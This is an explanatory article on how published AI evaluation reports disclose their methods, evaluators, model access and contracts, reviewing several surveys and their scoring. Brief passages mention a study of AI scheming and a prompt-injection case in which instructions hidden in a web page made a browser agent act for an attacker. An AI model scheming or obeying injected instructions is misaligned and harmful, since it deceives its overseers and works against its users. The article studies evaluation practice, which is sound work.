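# What published AI evaluation reports disclose about their methods, evaluators and model access

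## What is an AI evaluation report, and what does a reader need to know about it?

An AI evaluation report presents the results of tests on an AI model. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as write software or find weaknesses in a computer network. Others measure how it behaves, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime. Government institutes, independent testing organisations and the companies that build the models all publish these reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) also applies the term to reports that an outside tester writes privately for a company.

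Readers need some facts about a test to interpret its result. The same score can come from two days of work or two months, and from the developer's own staff or a firm with no stake in the outcome. A report's contextual information covers who ran the test, how, with what access to the model, on what terms, and who checked the work.

### Who writes the reports, and who reads them

A system card is a document a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model, its tests and its safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and classifiers that limit what a deployed model will do. "Model card" is the older name. Strictly, a model card covers only the model, while a system card also covers the product around it, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that in practice each often includes material that belongs in the other. A technical report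 is closer to a scientific paper. The developer's researchers write it largely for other researchers, and it includes both the test results and an account of how they built the model. Meta published both a paper and a card for its Llama 3 models in July 2024.

Government institutes write their own reports. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results in late 2024. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also publish their own reports. Sometimes the same evaluation appears twice, at length on the evaluator's site and in a paragraph of the developer's system card.

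Developers, buyers, investors, insurers and regulators all have reasons to read these documents. Developers use test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. Buyers choosing a system to license typically rely on both the company's own assessments and outside ones. Investors and insurers want similar information, and some insurers exclude harm from AI partly because they have so little data on the risk. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluation reports include that evidence.

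It is less certain whether all these people read the reports. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, whose answers suggested that specialists write the reports for other specialists, and that policymakers skim them because they lack time and technical background. Ten interviews are a small sample, but they suggest one reason why reports omit contextual information. When explaining why reports leave out how evaluators were chosen and trained, one interviewee mentioned a lack of time and a belief that the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

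The format is older than the current generation of models. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed it from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. They proposed similar sheets for the datasets that developers use to train and test models, with questions about who created and funded the dataset and how the data collectors were paid. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to models. Their card was one or two pages long and covered intended uses, test data and results for different groups of people. It also named the developer, partly so that readers could spot potential conflicts of interest. Model cards became common, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed some 32,000 of them. But the original template, as Dhar and colleagues point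 out, has no dedicated place for safety tests and risk assessments. Both are now central to evaluating general-purpose models.

### Evaluations, audits and red-teaming

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them. Examples include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and studies of whether people do better at some task with a model's help. Another example is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully or break its rules. Red-teaming involves more improvisation than a benchmark, so the outcome depends heavily on the red-teamers' skill.

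The meaning of "audit" varies more. Staufer and colleagues use it for a formalised evaluation that an organisation carries out systematically, whether inside or outside the developer. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" more narrowly. Their definition requires an outside party to verify a company's safety claims, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. In January 2026 they wrote that such auditing did not yet exist, although they saw a few early examples of its lowest level. The same piece of work could therefore be an audit in one paper and an ordinary evaluation in another. "Evaluator", meaning the person or organisation that runs the test, is less ambiguous.

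First-party evaluation is testing by the model's own developer, and third-party evaluation is testing by an outside organisation. One argument for using outsiders is that developers otherwise judge their own work. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a 2024 workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the organisation Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". But a developer's staff know far more about the model than outsiders do, and outsiders often lack the access they need to assess a risk properly. Third-party evaluators may not be fully independent either, because they depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad told the same workshop that the company's outside evaluations included red-teaming through a network that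 OpenAI runs, specialist assessments by bodies such as the government institutes, and independent research, some of which the company funds. A reader who learns only that "external experts" tested a model does not know which of these relationships applied.

Evaluations also differ in whether they test a model's capabilities or its propensities, meaning its tendencies. A capability test measures whether the model can do something, such as plan a break-in to a company's network, and the evaluator tries to get the model's best performance. A propensity test measures whether the model tends to do something, such as deceive its user, without being pushed to. The two tests need different conditions. Safeguards interfere with a capability test, because a refusal hides what the model could have done, but they belong in a test of how the released product behaves. A good result on one test doesn't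 imply a good result on the other, since a model may be able to write malicious code but almost never do so, or may readily attempt it but do it badly.

### One claim, from design to publication

Staufer and colleagues divide evaluation into three stages: designing the test, running it, and publishing the results. An invented example shows what a reader would want to know about each stage. A company is about to release a new model, and its system card contains a single claim about cyberattacks, which is that an outside firm tested the model and concluded "no dangerous capability found".

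To define "dangerous", the firm wrote fifty hacking exercises and agreed with the company that a model would count as dangerous if it solved at least half of them. Another firm might have set the threshold at ten, or written exercises about a different kind of attack. Brundage and colleagues find that organisations differ substantially over what counts as a dangerous capability, and that the criteria for passing or failing are often implicit. So the reader needs to know which threat the firm had in mind and what threshold it set.

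The reader also needs to know who the firm was, whether its staff had any experience of hacking, how the company picked it, and who paid. A company that can choose freely among evaluators can choose a lenient one, a practice known as "opinion shopping". It can also hire three and mention only the one with the most reassuring result, and the wording of its claim would be the same in either case.

The firm then had access to the model for nine days. On the fourth day, the company replaced it with a newer version. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a practical problem for outside evaluators, because an update during a test invalidates the earlier results. They also note that overloaded providers sometimes substitute a weaker or compressed model without telling anyone. Evaluators have limited means of detecting the switch. Unless the card identifies the version the firm tested, a reader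 cannot tell whether it is the version customers will use.

The model solved 15 of the 50 exercises, well below the company's danger threshold of 25. But the safeguards were on, and the model refused to attempt 25 of the exercises. It solved 15 of the 25 it tried, or 60%. If the exercises it refused were no harder than the rest, the same model without safeguards would solve about 30 of the 50 and count as dangerous under the company's own rule. The company's claim is defensible as a description of what an ordinary customer could get out of the product that week, but it is probably false as a description of what the model can do, which is what the word "capability" suggests. Someone who finds a way around the safeguards would have access to the more capable model. Evaluators therefore ask for versions of a model with minimal safeguards when they test capabilities, and whether the safeguards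 were on or off may be the most valuable detail a report can include.

Nine days is not unusually short. Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and often only days, according to Brundage and colleagues, whereas certification in aviation takes months. Time matters because a model seldom performs its best at the first attempt. The firm has to find prompts that work and give the model suitable tools, and if a faulty connection takes up two of the nine days, only seven are left for this work. Rushing it tends to lower the score, which makes the model look safer in this kind of test.

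After the firm wrote a thirty-page report, the company published a single sentence about the evaluation. The contract determines who had final approval of that sentence. Brundage and colleagues write that contracts for AI evaluations are almost always confidential and negotiated case by case, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of work that involves non-public information. A reader would want to know whether the firm approved the sentence, whether it is free to publish its own report, and whether the company ruled out any test the firm asked to run. The test date would also help, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the test can mislead within weeks.

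Some of the thirty pages ought to stay private, since a detailed account of a hacking test could help a hacker. Brundage and colleagues accept such reasons but think they fall far short of explaining all the gaps in public reports. In the invented case, it is hard to see what an attacker would gain from knowing the firm's name, the number of days or who paid the firm.

### A good test, a good report and a safe model

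A reader of the company's sentence might be asking whether the test was any good, whether the company reported it properly, or whether the model is safe. These questions are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers. The firm could have done excellent work, with safeguards off and two months of access, and the company could still have summarized it in one uninformative line. Or the firm could have run a weak test and described each of its weaknesses frankly. That description is arguably more useful to an outsider than the uninformative line, because the outsider at least knows how much to discount the result.

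Evaluation results alone can't establish that a model is safe. The worst behaviour that evaluators find is only a lower bound on the harm the model could do, and even if a careful search finds nothing, a longer or cleverer one might. A hacking test also gives no information about biological weapons, and a capability test gives little about whether the model deceives people. Some of the risk depends on how well the company guards the model against theft or watches for misuse.

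Surveys of evaluation reports measure the quality of the reporting. Staufer and colleagues scored how thoroughly each report covered the relevant facts and did not judge how well the evaluators had done their job. Under their rules, a report that discloses that nobody reviewed the work, and justifies that choice, gets full marks for the item on review. Similarly, Gebru and colleagues did not intend the datasheets they proposed to be proof of what a dataset contains. The scores in such a survey are therefore not evidence of whether a test was good or a model is safe. A high score does mean that an outsider has enough information to start judging the test, which a buyer who reads only "no dangerous capability found" lacks.

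## What did the 2025 survey of twenty reports find?

In April 2025, Staufer and colleagues published *Audit Cards*, which scored twenty evaluation reports released between 2023 and early 2025. Each report received 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine kinds of contextual information, and the average was 0.86. Most reports gave a reasonable account of what the evaluators tested and how. Far fewer described the evaluators, and hardly any covered the terms on which the evaluators worked. *Audit Cards* also examines 21 laws, standards and company policies and draws on expert interviews.

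### How the checklist came together

Staufer and colleagues began with earlier research to decide what a report should contain. They searched for work on AI auditing, the science of evaluations, best practices and reporting, and judged relevance by title. This left only eight papers. They then widened the search to related subjects, such as transparency, the technical design of evaluations, and how social and institutional circumstances affect a system in use. The final list has 25 papers, including the datasheets proposal by Gebru and colleagues.

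Next they listed 24 aspects of an evaluation that a report might describe, including the evaluators' expertise, their access to the model, their contracts and the peer review of their work. In each paper, they gave every aspect 2 points if it was a central argument, 1 if it was a minor one and 0 if the paper didn't cover it. They refined the list over four rounds, favouring aspects that evaluators could act on, and used expert advice to sort and rank the rest.

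The result has three principles and six features. The principles are that, throughout a report, its authors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and set out the limitations of the work. Assumptions include the context in which people will use the system. For example, evaluators running a hacking test might assume that attackers will reach the model through an ordinary customer account. Someone with a stolen copy of the model would not face the same restrictions, so readers concerned about theft need to know about that assumption.

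The features are more specific, and Staufer and colleagues label them who, what, how, access, integrity and review. Integrity, short for process integrity, covers how the evaluators got the job, who paid them and how, what their contracts prevented them from doing or publishing, and whether they had conflicts of interest. The finished checklist divides the six features into about seventy questions. About fifteen are on integrity, including whether the evaluators had previously received money from the organisation they were evaluating and whether they had any incentive to find flaws.

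Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators use this checklist to fill in an "audit card", a structured summary of the context of their work. They describe it as a flexible guide, since some questions won't apply to every test. They also concede that filling it in takes time, which evaluators often lack, and could burden small organisations most.

The annotations of the 25 papers show how much support each part of the checklist had in earlier research. The context in which people will use a system comes up in 23 papers, more than any other aspect. Twelve discuss the evaluators' level of access, ten of them as a central argument, and only four discuss evaluators' pay or contracts. The list of 24 aspects doesn't name conflicts of interest or obsolescence criteria (the changes that would make a result out of date). Both are in the finished checklist, so they were probably added in the later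 rounds. Marking a report down for omitting something is harsher when few people had asked for it.

### The averages

Some of the twenty reports come from developers. They include papers introducing new models, such as Mistral's, DeepSeek's on R1 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 1.5, as well as OpenAI's system card for o1. Others come from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research's study of scheming (when a model covertly pursues aims that its users or developers don't share) and the two joint reports by the British and American government institutes.

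A score of 0 means that a report had nothing on an item, 2 means full disclosure, and 1 covers everything in between. These are the averages for the six features:

| Feature | What the checklist covers | Average (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| What | Version of the model, parts of the system left out, threats in mind, obsolescence criteria | 1.25 |
| How | Method, reasons for thinking it measures the right thing, how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
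| Review | Checks on the work, ways to send corrections, clarity of the summary and definitions, who receives the results | 1.10 |
| Who | Evaluators' expertise, experience, training and background | 0.75 |
| Access | Access to the model and its documentation; time, staff and computing power | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Selection, conflicts of interest, pay and contracts | 0.15 |

"What", "how" and "review" together average 1.17, while "who", "access" and "integrity" average 0.42, so the overall figure of 0.86 describes neither group well.

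Three of the twenty reports disclosed anything about integrity, and seven specified the evaluators' access or resources. The average scores were 0.15 for integrity and 0.35 for access, which correspond to totals of three and seven points across the twenty reports. Each report that disclosed something about a feature must therefore have scored 1 on it. No report scored 2 on either feature, so even the fullest disclosures about integrity and access were incomplete.

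Disclosure about integrity was worse than the average suggests. Staufer and colleagues found that the three disclosures mostly concerned human baselines, which are groups of people who attempt the same tasks as the model so that evaluators can compare the results. A report might explain these people's contractual arrangements but omit the evaluators'. Knowing the baseline group's arrangements helps readers interpret the comparison, since people who earn more for a good performance may try harder. But the twenty reports included almost nothing to help readers judge whether the evaluators had a reason to please the developer.

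The survey credited seven reports with disclosing access, but fewer may have described access to the model itself, because the feature also covers time, computing power and other resources. A report could earn its point by stating how long the work took, without explaining whether the safeguards were on.

Twelve of the twenty reports included something about the evaluators' expertise, meaning their relevant knowledge and experience, such as a career in computer security. Three included something about their background, meaning their cultural and demographic make-up and the groups whose perspectives they bring. Staufer and colleagues think background matters most in studies of how people use a model, where the evaluators' own position can affect how they interpret what they see. It presumably has less effect on tests of whether a model can break into a server. Omitting expertise, as eight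 reports did, is harder to excuse, because a reader can't tell whether the evaluators would have recognised a dangerous result.

The average review score of 1.10 is weak evidence that anyone checked the evaluators' work, because the score also covers features such as clear summaries and definitions of technical terms. Only six reports mentioned some form of review, and nine mentioned a way of giving feedback. Even if these were fifteen different reports and each earned one point, they would account for only 15 of the 22 points needed for an average of 1.10 across twenty reports. At least some of the other points probably came from the summaries and definitions, and scientists and company researchers already write summaries routinely.

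The highest-scoring feature, "what", has a similar gap, since none of the twenty reports included obsolescence criteria. The evaluators could have written, for instance, that the result would no longer hold once the model could browse the web. Without such a statement, readers have to decide for themselves when to stop relying on the result.

Among the three principles, assumptions had the lowest average, at 0.56. The overall figure implies that justifications and limitations together averaged about 1.2, close to the scores for "what" and "how". So the evaluators were fairly willing to explain their choices and admit weaknesses, but less willing to state their assumptions. In this case, a lack of attention in the research literature can't explain the low score, because the earlier papers discussed context of use, which belongs under assumptions, more often than any other subject.

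### Differences between reports

The averages for individual reports range from 0.22 to 1.44. The points in this table are the totals that the averages imply.

| Report | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2 of 18 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 of 18 | 0.22 |
| Google DeepMind, three documents | 5, 6 and 9 of 18 | 0.56, 0.67 and 1.00 |
| UK–US institutes, two joint reports | 10 of 16 each | 1.25 each |
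| Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.5 | 13 of 18 | 1.44 |

Each average is the sum of a report's scores divided by the number of items. Gemini 1.5 scored 13 points across nine items, an average of 13 ÷ 9 = 1.44. No report got more than one point each for access and integrity, so at least 11 of those 13 points came from the other seven items, and the paper must have earned the full two points on at least four of them. At the other end of the range, DeepSeek R1 averaged 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22, so it earned either two points on one item or one point on each of two items.

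Google DeepMind produced both the Gemini 1.5 paper and a document with fewer than half as many points. Its four documents average 0.92, close to the figure for the whole sample, but that average hides how much they differ. It is therefore hard to predict from the developer alone how much context its next report will contain. The kind of document may matter more, since a long research paper has room for details that a short card leaves out.

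The two institutes' joint reports scored well, but a developer's own paper scored higher, so the sample doesn't support a simple rule that outside evaluators disclose more than developers. Gemini 1.5 and one of the joint reports were also among the four that included information on whether the work had gone through peer review or quality assurance before publication.

### Two averages with missing scores

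The table lists 16 available points for the joint reports and 18 for the others, because the joint reports' printed average of 1.25 can't come from nine whole-number scores. A total of 11 would give 1.22 and a total of 12 would give 1.33. Ten points over eight items give 1.25, so one score must be missing from each joint report's average.

The calculations evidently omitted the assumptions scores for the two joint reports. The average for assumptions is given as 0.56, but an average over twenty reports has to be a multiple of 0.05. Without the joint reports, ten points over 18 reports come to 0.56. Blank spreadsheet cells or a decision that the item didn't apply would have this effect.

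The omission makes little difference to the findings. Restoring the two scores would put the average for "assumptions" between 0.50 and 0.70, depending on what they were, still above "access" and below "who". Each joint report would average between 1.11 and 1.33, still well above the overall figure and below Gemini 1.5. But the printed averages for these two reports are not strictly comparable with those for the rest, which matters when ranking the reports by score.

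### How much weight the scores can bear

Staufer and colleagues chose the twenty reports and acknowledge that their analysis is not exhaustive. A chosen sample can show that certain omissions occur, even in prominent reports, but it can't establish how common they are among all published reports. Even a random sample of twenty would give imprecise estimates. Using the usual 95% confidence interval, three disclosures out of twenty would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%, and the seven disclosures on access with a rate from about 15% to 59%. No report had obsolescence criteria, but as many as one in six reports in the wider population could have them.

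The twenty reports are also less varied than their number suggests, because nine of them come from three sources. Google DeepMind wrote four, METR wrote three, and the British and American institutes wrote two together. Reports from the same source are likely to share a template, a legal department and some authors. If one of these organisations had a policy of never discussing contracts, several zeros for integrity would result from that one policy.

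A more serious problem is that the survey mixes model papers with third-party evaluations. When a developer's researchers test their own model, the conflict of interest is obvious, and a reader can usually work out who employs them and that they could, in principle, get full access. A paper that omits these points loses marks for facts a reader could largely guess, although the reader may still not know how long the tests took or whether the safeguards were on. Readers have no comparable way to guess an outside evaluator's circumstances. The evaluator might have had a week with the public product or two months with an unrestricted version, and it might have worked for free or for a large fee.

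Staufer and colleagues recognise part of this problem, writing that some features matter more in some contexts and that prior relationships with the developer matter more in external evaluations. But their averages give all nine items equal weight for every kind of report. Scoring the model papers and the third-party evaluations separately would have been more informative, even though each group would have been very small. The scores of 0.22 for Mistral and DeepSeek R1 are best read as describing what those papers contain. They are weak evidence that Mistral or DeepSeek is more secretive than an organisation whose reports exist only to present evaluations.

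A survey of individual documents can also miss facts that an organisation publishes elsewhere. METR's online list of its work, *Evaluation reports*, labels all three METR reports in the sample "Partnership" and its later evaluation of DeepSeek-V3 "No company involvement". These labels show whether the developer cooperated but give no information about payment or the right to publish.

Staufer and colleagues admit that the scale is coarse. The checklist has about ten questions on access and about fifteen on integrity, but each feature gets a single score out of 2. Averaging across reports hides more detail. The 1.25 for "what" could mean that 15 reports gave partial information and five gave full information, or that 12 gave full information, one gave partial information and seven gave none. A reader would have far more reason to worry in the second case. The two lowest scores, for access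 and integrity, are the easiest to interpret because the counts of seven and three fix their distributions.

The results depend heavily on how strictly the scorers applied the scale. Researchers who classify documents often have two people score the same ones independently, and then report how often they agree. Staufer and colleagues list the sample size and the simplicity of the scale among their limitations, but not possible disagreement between scorers. Some of their counts show how easily it could arise. They find some form of review in six reports but peer review or quality assurance in only four, and feedback mechanisms in nine but an option for public feedback and corrections in only five. Narrower definitions could explain the lower figures, but the differences still show how much a count can change when a scorer interprets a category slightly differently.

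For the rarest disclosures, the percentage of reports on which two scorers agree would not be enough to show that the scoring is reliable. If two people each gave a point for integrity to three of the twenty reports at random, they would still agree on about 75% of the reports on average, because both would give most of them a zero. A useful measure has to subtract this chance agreement. There are also so few of these disclosures that a single extra point would raise the average for integrity from 0.15 to 0.20, an increase of a third. It would take many such changes to bring integrity near the 1.25 for "what", so the broad ranking is much safer than the exact figures.

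The scoring may also be unfair, because Staufer and colleagues scored the reports against their own checklist and then recommended that checklist as the remedy. None of the evaluators could have used it, because all twenty reports came out first. A low score therefore shows how far a report was from a new proposal rather than from an accepted standard. Members of the team also led two of the 25 papers behind the checklist, Stephen Casper one on evaluators' access and Anka Reuel one on the quality of benchmarks.

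How much this objection matters depends on the item. Twelve of the 25 papers discussed the level of access, and most of those twelve were not by the team, so evaluators had good reason to know that readers would want this information. They had less reason to know this about pay and contracts, which only four papers discussed, and even less about obsolescence criteria. But evaluators don't need a published standard to see why a reader would want to know who paid for a test. The objection is a good reason not to blame them too harshly for leaving these facts out, though the facts are just as useful to readers.

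The scores measure disclosure, not good practice, and nobody can tell from a report alone whether what it discloses is true. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large social media platforms, likewise analysed what auditors reported doing and could not verify that they had done it. It used the public versions of the reports, which omit the confidential parts, and says that interviews might be impossible because the auditors had signed confidentiality agreements. Staufer and colleagues accept that disclosures can be false, but point out that other fields deal with this problem through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action, which requires someone to have made a specific claim.

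The reports are also old for this field. All twenty date from before March 2025, and METR's three came out in September 2024, October 2024 and January 2025. By November 2025, METR had listed eight more. The survey covers reports on models such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced several times, so its scores can't be carried over to reports on newer models. There is little sign that the problem has gone away, however. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still found public reporting on third-party audits inconsistent, even between reports from the same developer, and cited analyses suggesting that its quality had declined.

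## Do other surveys find the same gaps?

Four later surveys support one of the main findings of *Audit Cards*, that public documents give little detail about testing by outsiders. However, they count different things, and none gives a separate figure for disclosure of how evaluators were chosen, paid or contractually bound. *Audit Cards* is therefore still the only source for its worst result, three disclosures about integrity in twenty reports.

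### What thirteen companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Each score relates to the company's flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products build on. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the team searched company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. Companies earned points for facts they had published anywhere, whereas *Audit Cards* could miss facts published outside the evaluation report.

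Disclosure still had large gaps. All thirteen companies except Midjourney, which makes an image generator, published results on their model's capabilities. But only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how much of the test material was already in the model's training data, an overlap that can inflate scores.

Companies reported less about risks than about capabilities. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results when the model came out. One reason for the difference, Wan and colleagues suggest, is that good capability results help to sell a model, whereas publishing risks could encourage lawsuits.

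Two of the five indicators on risk concern outside evaluators. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met the first, which requires a company to disclose the parties it contracted to evaluate risks. Judging by the published scores, only IBM and Writer met the second, which requires a company to disclose the external entities that evaluated the model before deployment. The thirteen companies earned 21 points on risk, of which nine were for listing the risks they had considered, four for publishing evaluations, one for making an evaluation reproducible and five for disclosing contractors. The individual scores show that the remaining two points went to IBM and Writer.

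It is odd that Anthropic and OpenAI did not earn this point, since the British and American institutes had already published joint reports on earlier models from both companies. The notes on each indicator list what a company must disclose to satisfy it, and they probably require more than the evaluators' names. The result therefore doesn't show that eleven companies kept their outside evaluators secret.

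Wan and colleagues found that only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they give some outsiders specialised access to their models, and roughly how many users have it. This indicator covers a company's general access arrangements, so a company could satisfy it without explaining what access an evaluator had in any particular test, which is what *Audit Cards* looked for.

The scoring was fairly reliable. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. With an average score of about 41, they would have agreed on about 52% by chance.

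In the index's best-known result, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This is weak evidence that companies became more secretive about their evaluations. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and the team made several others stricter. The number of companies submitting their own reports also fell from 14 to seven, and companies that took part more actively tended to score higher. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model.

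### Thirty AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, with limited human involvement. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of thirty prominent agents, using material that was public at the end of 2025. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of the 240 fields about safety, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with 8% of the other fields.

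For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information on third-party testing. The index documents third-party testing for only three agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

The remaining four agents are in neither group. In the index, "None found" means that the annotators found no public information, and "None" means that they confirmed something was absent. Some of the four may therefore be confirmed cases of no outside testing, and others may have disclosed too little to count. HubSpot had a firm called PacketLabs try to break into Breeze, its tool for building business agents, but published neither the method nor the results.

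The annotators recorded only information specific to each agent, so they left out tests of the underlying model. Nearly all the agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, which outsiders may have tested thoroughly. The 23 blanks therefore don't rule out extensive outside testing of the models. But testing the model can't replace testing the agent, because the tools and permissions that a developer adds also affect what the system can do. Perplexity's Comet, for example, is a browser agent that gives the user little chance to intervene. Security researchers found that instructions hidden in a web page could make it act on an attacker's behalf. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no third-party testing of it.

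The mix of products also affects the totals. Thirteen of the thirty agents are business automation platforms, whose developers mostly treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance. Two thirds of the safety fields for these platforms were blank, compared with 44% for chat products. A sample with fewer business platforms would probably have had a smaller share of blank safety fields.

All the companies had four weeks to correct their entries before publication, but only four offered substantive comments, so the lack of corrections from the rest is poor evidence that their entries are right. The paper is also inconsistent about how many agents have their own system card. Its findings list four, but a case study describes ChatGPT Agent as one of only two.

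### Developers and outsiders on social impact

The transparency index and the agent index both cover whether outside testing took place and who did it. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders wrote. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, such as papers and leaderboards. Most of the later sources came from third parties, but 17 contained only developers' own results and 20 contained both developers' and third parties' results.

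The team scored how much detail each source gave on seven subjects:

- bias
- sensitive content
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content

A score of 0 meant the source reported no evaluation, and a score of 3 meant it gave enough detail to understand the results in context. First-party reporting averaged 0.77, and third-party reporting averaged 2.64.

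This comparison almost certainly exaggerates the difference. The release reports were general documents, and they received a zero for every subject they left out. The team found the third-party papers by searching for these subjects, and included only peer-reviewed ones. Their average can't include a zero for every subject a paper ignored, since a paper on bias alone would then score at most 3 out of 21, an average of 0.43 per subject. The comparison is therefore largely between specialist papers scored on their own subject and general documents scored on all seven. The gap persisted when the team analysed each subject separately, so the choice of subjects doesn't explain it, but the zeros and the peer-review requirement may explain part of it.

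The published first-party figure of 0.77 is also slightly misleading, because it presumably includes results that developers released later. The quarterly averages imply that the 186 release reports scored about 0.56.

The survey left out evaluations that developers had cooperated on, including those by METR and the UK's AISI, because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. So "third-party" here mostly means researchers who studied a model without the developer's involvement. The results can't show whether invited evaluators with special access disclose as much detail as academics who use the public product.

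Only 15 of the 186 release reports covered data and moderation labour, and third parties rarely covered it either. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for bias, but finding out how much energy its training used, or what its data workers earned, usually requires information from the company. Even a rigorous evaluation by outsiders can omit these subjects.

Some of these omissions look like choices. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. The samples are small, but the earlier scores show that this kind of reporting was once feasible. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from model developers, one of whom said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".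 If that is typical, a missing test result may reflect a company's priorities more than the difficulty of the test.

### Grades for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) goes beyond disclosure and grades how well companies manage safety. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. Its summer edition covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

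Outside testing falls under "Risk Assessment", which has six indicators. Three cover the company's own tests, and the other three cover independent review of its safety evaluations, external safety testing before deployment, and bug bounties (payments to people who report faults). No company scored above C+ in this area. OpenAI ranked first, partly because it worked with a variety of external testers, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the same letter grade.

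Eight of the nine companies also appear in the transparency index, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| Company | Risk indicators satisfied in the 2025 transparency index (out of 5) | Risk Assessment grade in the 2026 safety index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 3 | C+ |
| Google | 1 | C+ |
| Meta | 1 | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | F |
| xAI | 0 | D- |
| Alibaba | 0 | F |
| Mistral | 0 | F |

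The two rankings are similar, with Google as the main exception. It satisfied only one of the five disclosure indicators but received the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI. Possible reasons are that the experts were judging the quality of the testing, had evidence from another year, and could use Google DeepMind's answers to a private questionnaire that included six questions on external testing before deployment. A company's practices can be better than its disclosure, and a reader who has only its published reports can't tell whether they are.

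Grades could also be too low. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the questionnaire, and all four received a D- or an F for risk assessment. If one of them tests its models carefully but publishes little about it, the experts couldn't give it credit, so an F could reflect bad practice, a lack of disclosure or both.

The grades also don't separate external testing from internal testing, so a C+ could come from good work by the company's own staff and mediocre work by outsiders. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators. The Future of Life Institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or an average of an A and a D.

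### Audits that the law requires

All these surveys deal largely with voluntary reporting. Outside general-purpose AI, some audits are mandatory. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers in the city who use automated hiring tools to commission independent bias audits. The city's rules set out what the audits should report and what data they should use, which is generally historical data from the employer's own use of the tool but in some circumstances can come from other employers.

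*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. One auditor could examine the software itself while another worked only from a spreadsheet the employer supplied, and their results could look alike. An applicant would need to know which kind of audit it was and whether the employer supplied the data.

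*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) analyses a collection of audits conducted under the law. It discusses several problem areas, including the reliability of the data, the inclusion of different demographic groups, and the law's central measure, the impact ratio. This is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The ratio's accuracy depends on the underlying records, so a report that gives it without describing the data leaves out much of what a reader needs to judge it. Both authors work for Eticas.ai, which developed software to help employers comply with the law, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

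The law requires the auditor to be independent, whereas readers can't assume that the evaluators in a typical system card are. But requiring independent audits does not by itself make the audits comparable.

### How much the surveys agree

| Survey | Sample | Unit | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Audit Cards* | 20 reports, 2023 to early 2025 | Report | 0–2 on nine kinds of context | 7 disclose something about access or resources; 3 about integrity |
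| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, 2025 | Company and its flagship model | 100 yes-or-no indicators | 5 disclose contracted risk evaluators; 2 disclose specialised access |
| Staufer and colleagues (agents) | 30 agents, end of 2025 | Product | 45 fields of public information | 23 have no information on third-party testing |
| Reuel and colleagues | 186 release reports and 248 later sources | Model evaluation | 0–3 for detail on seven subjects | First-party average 0.77; third-party 2.64 |
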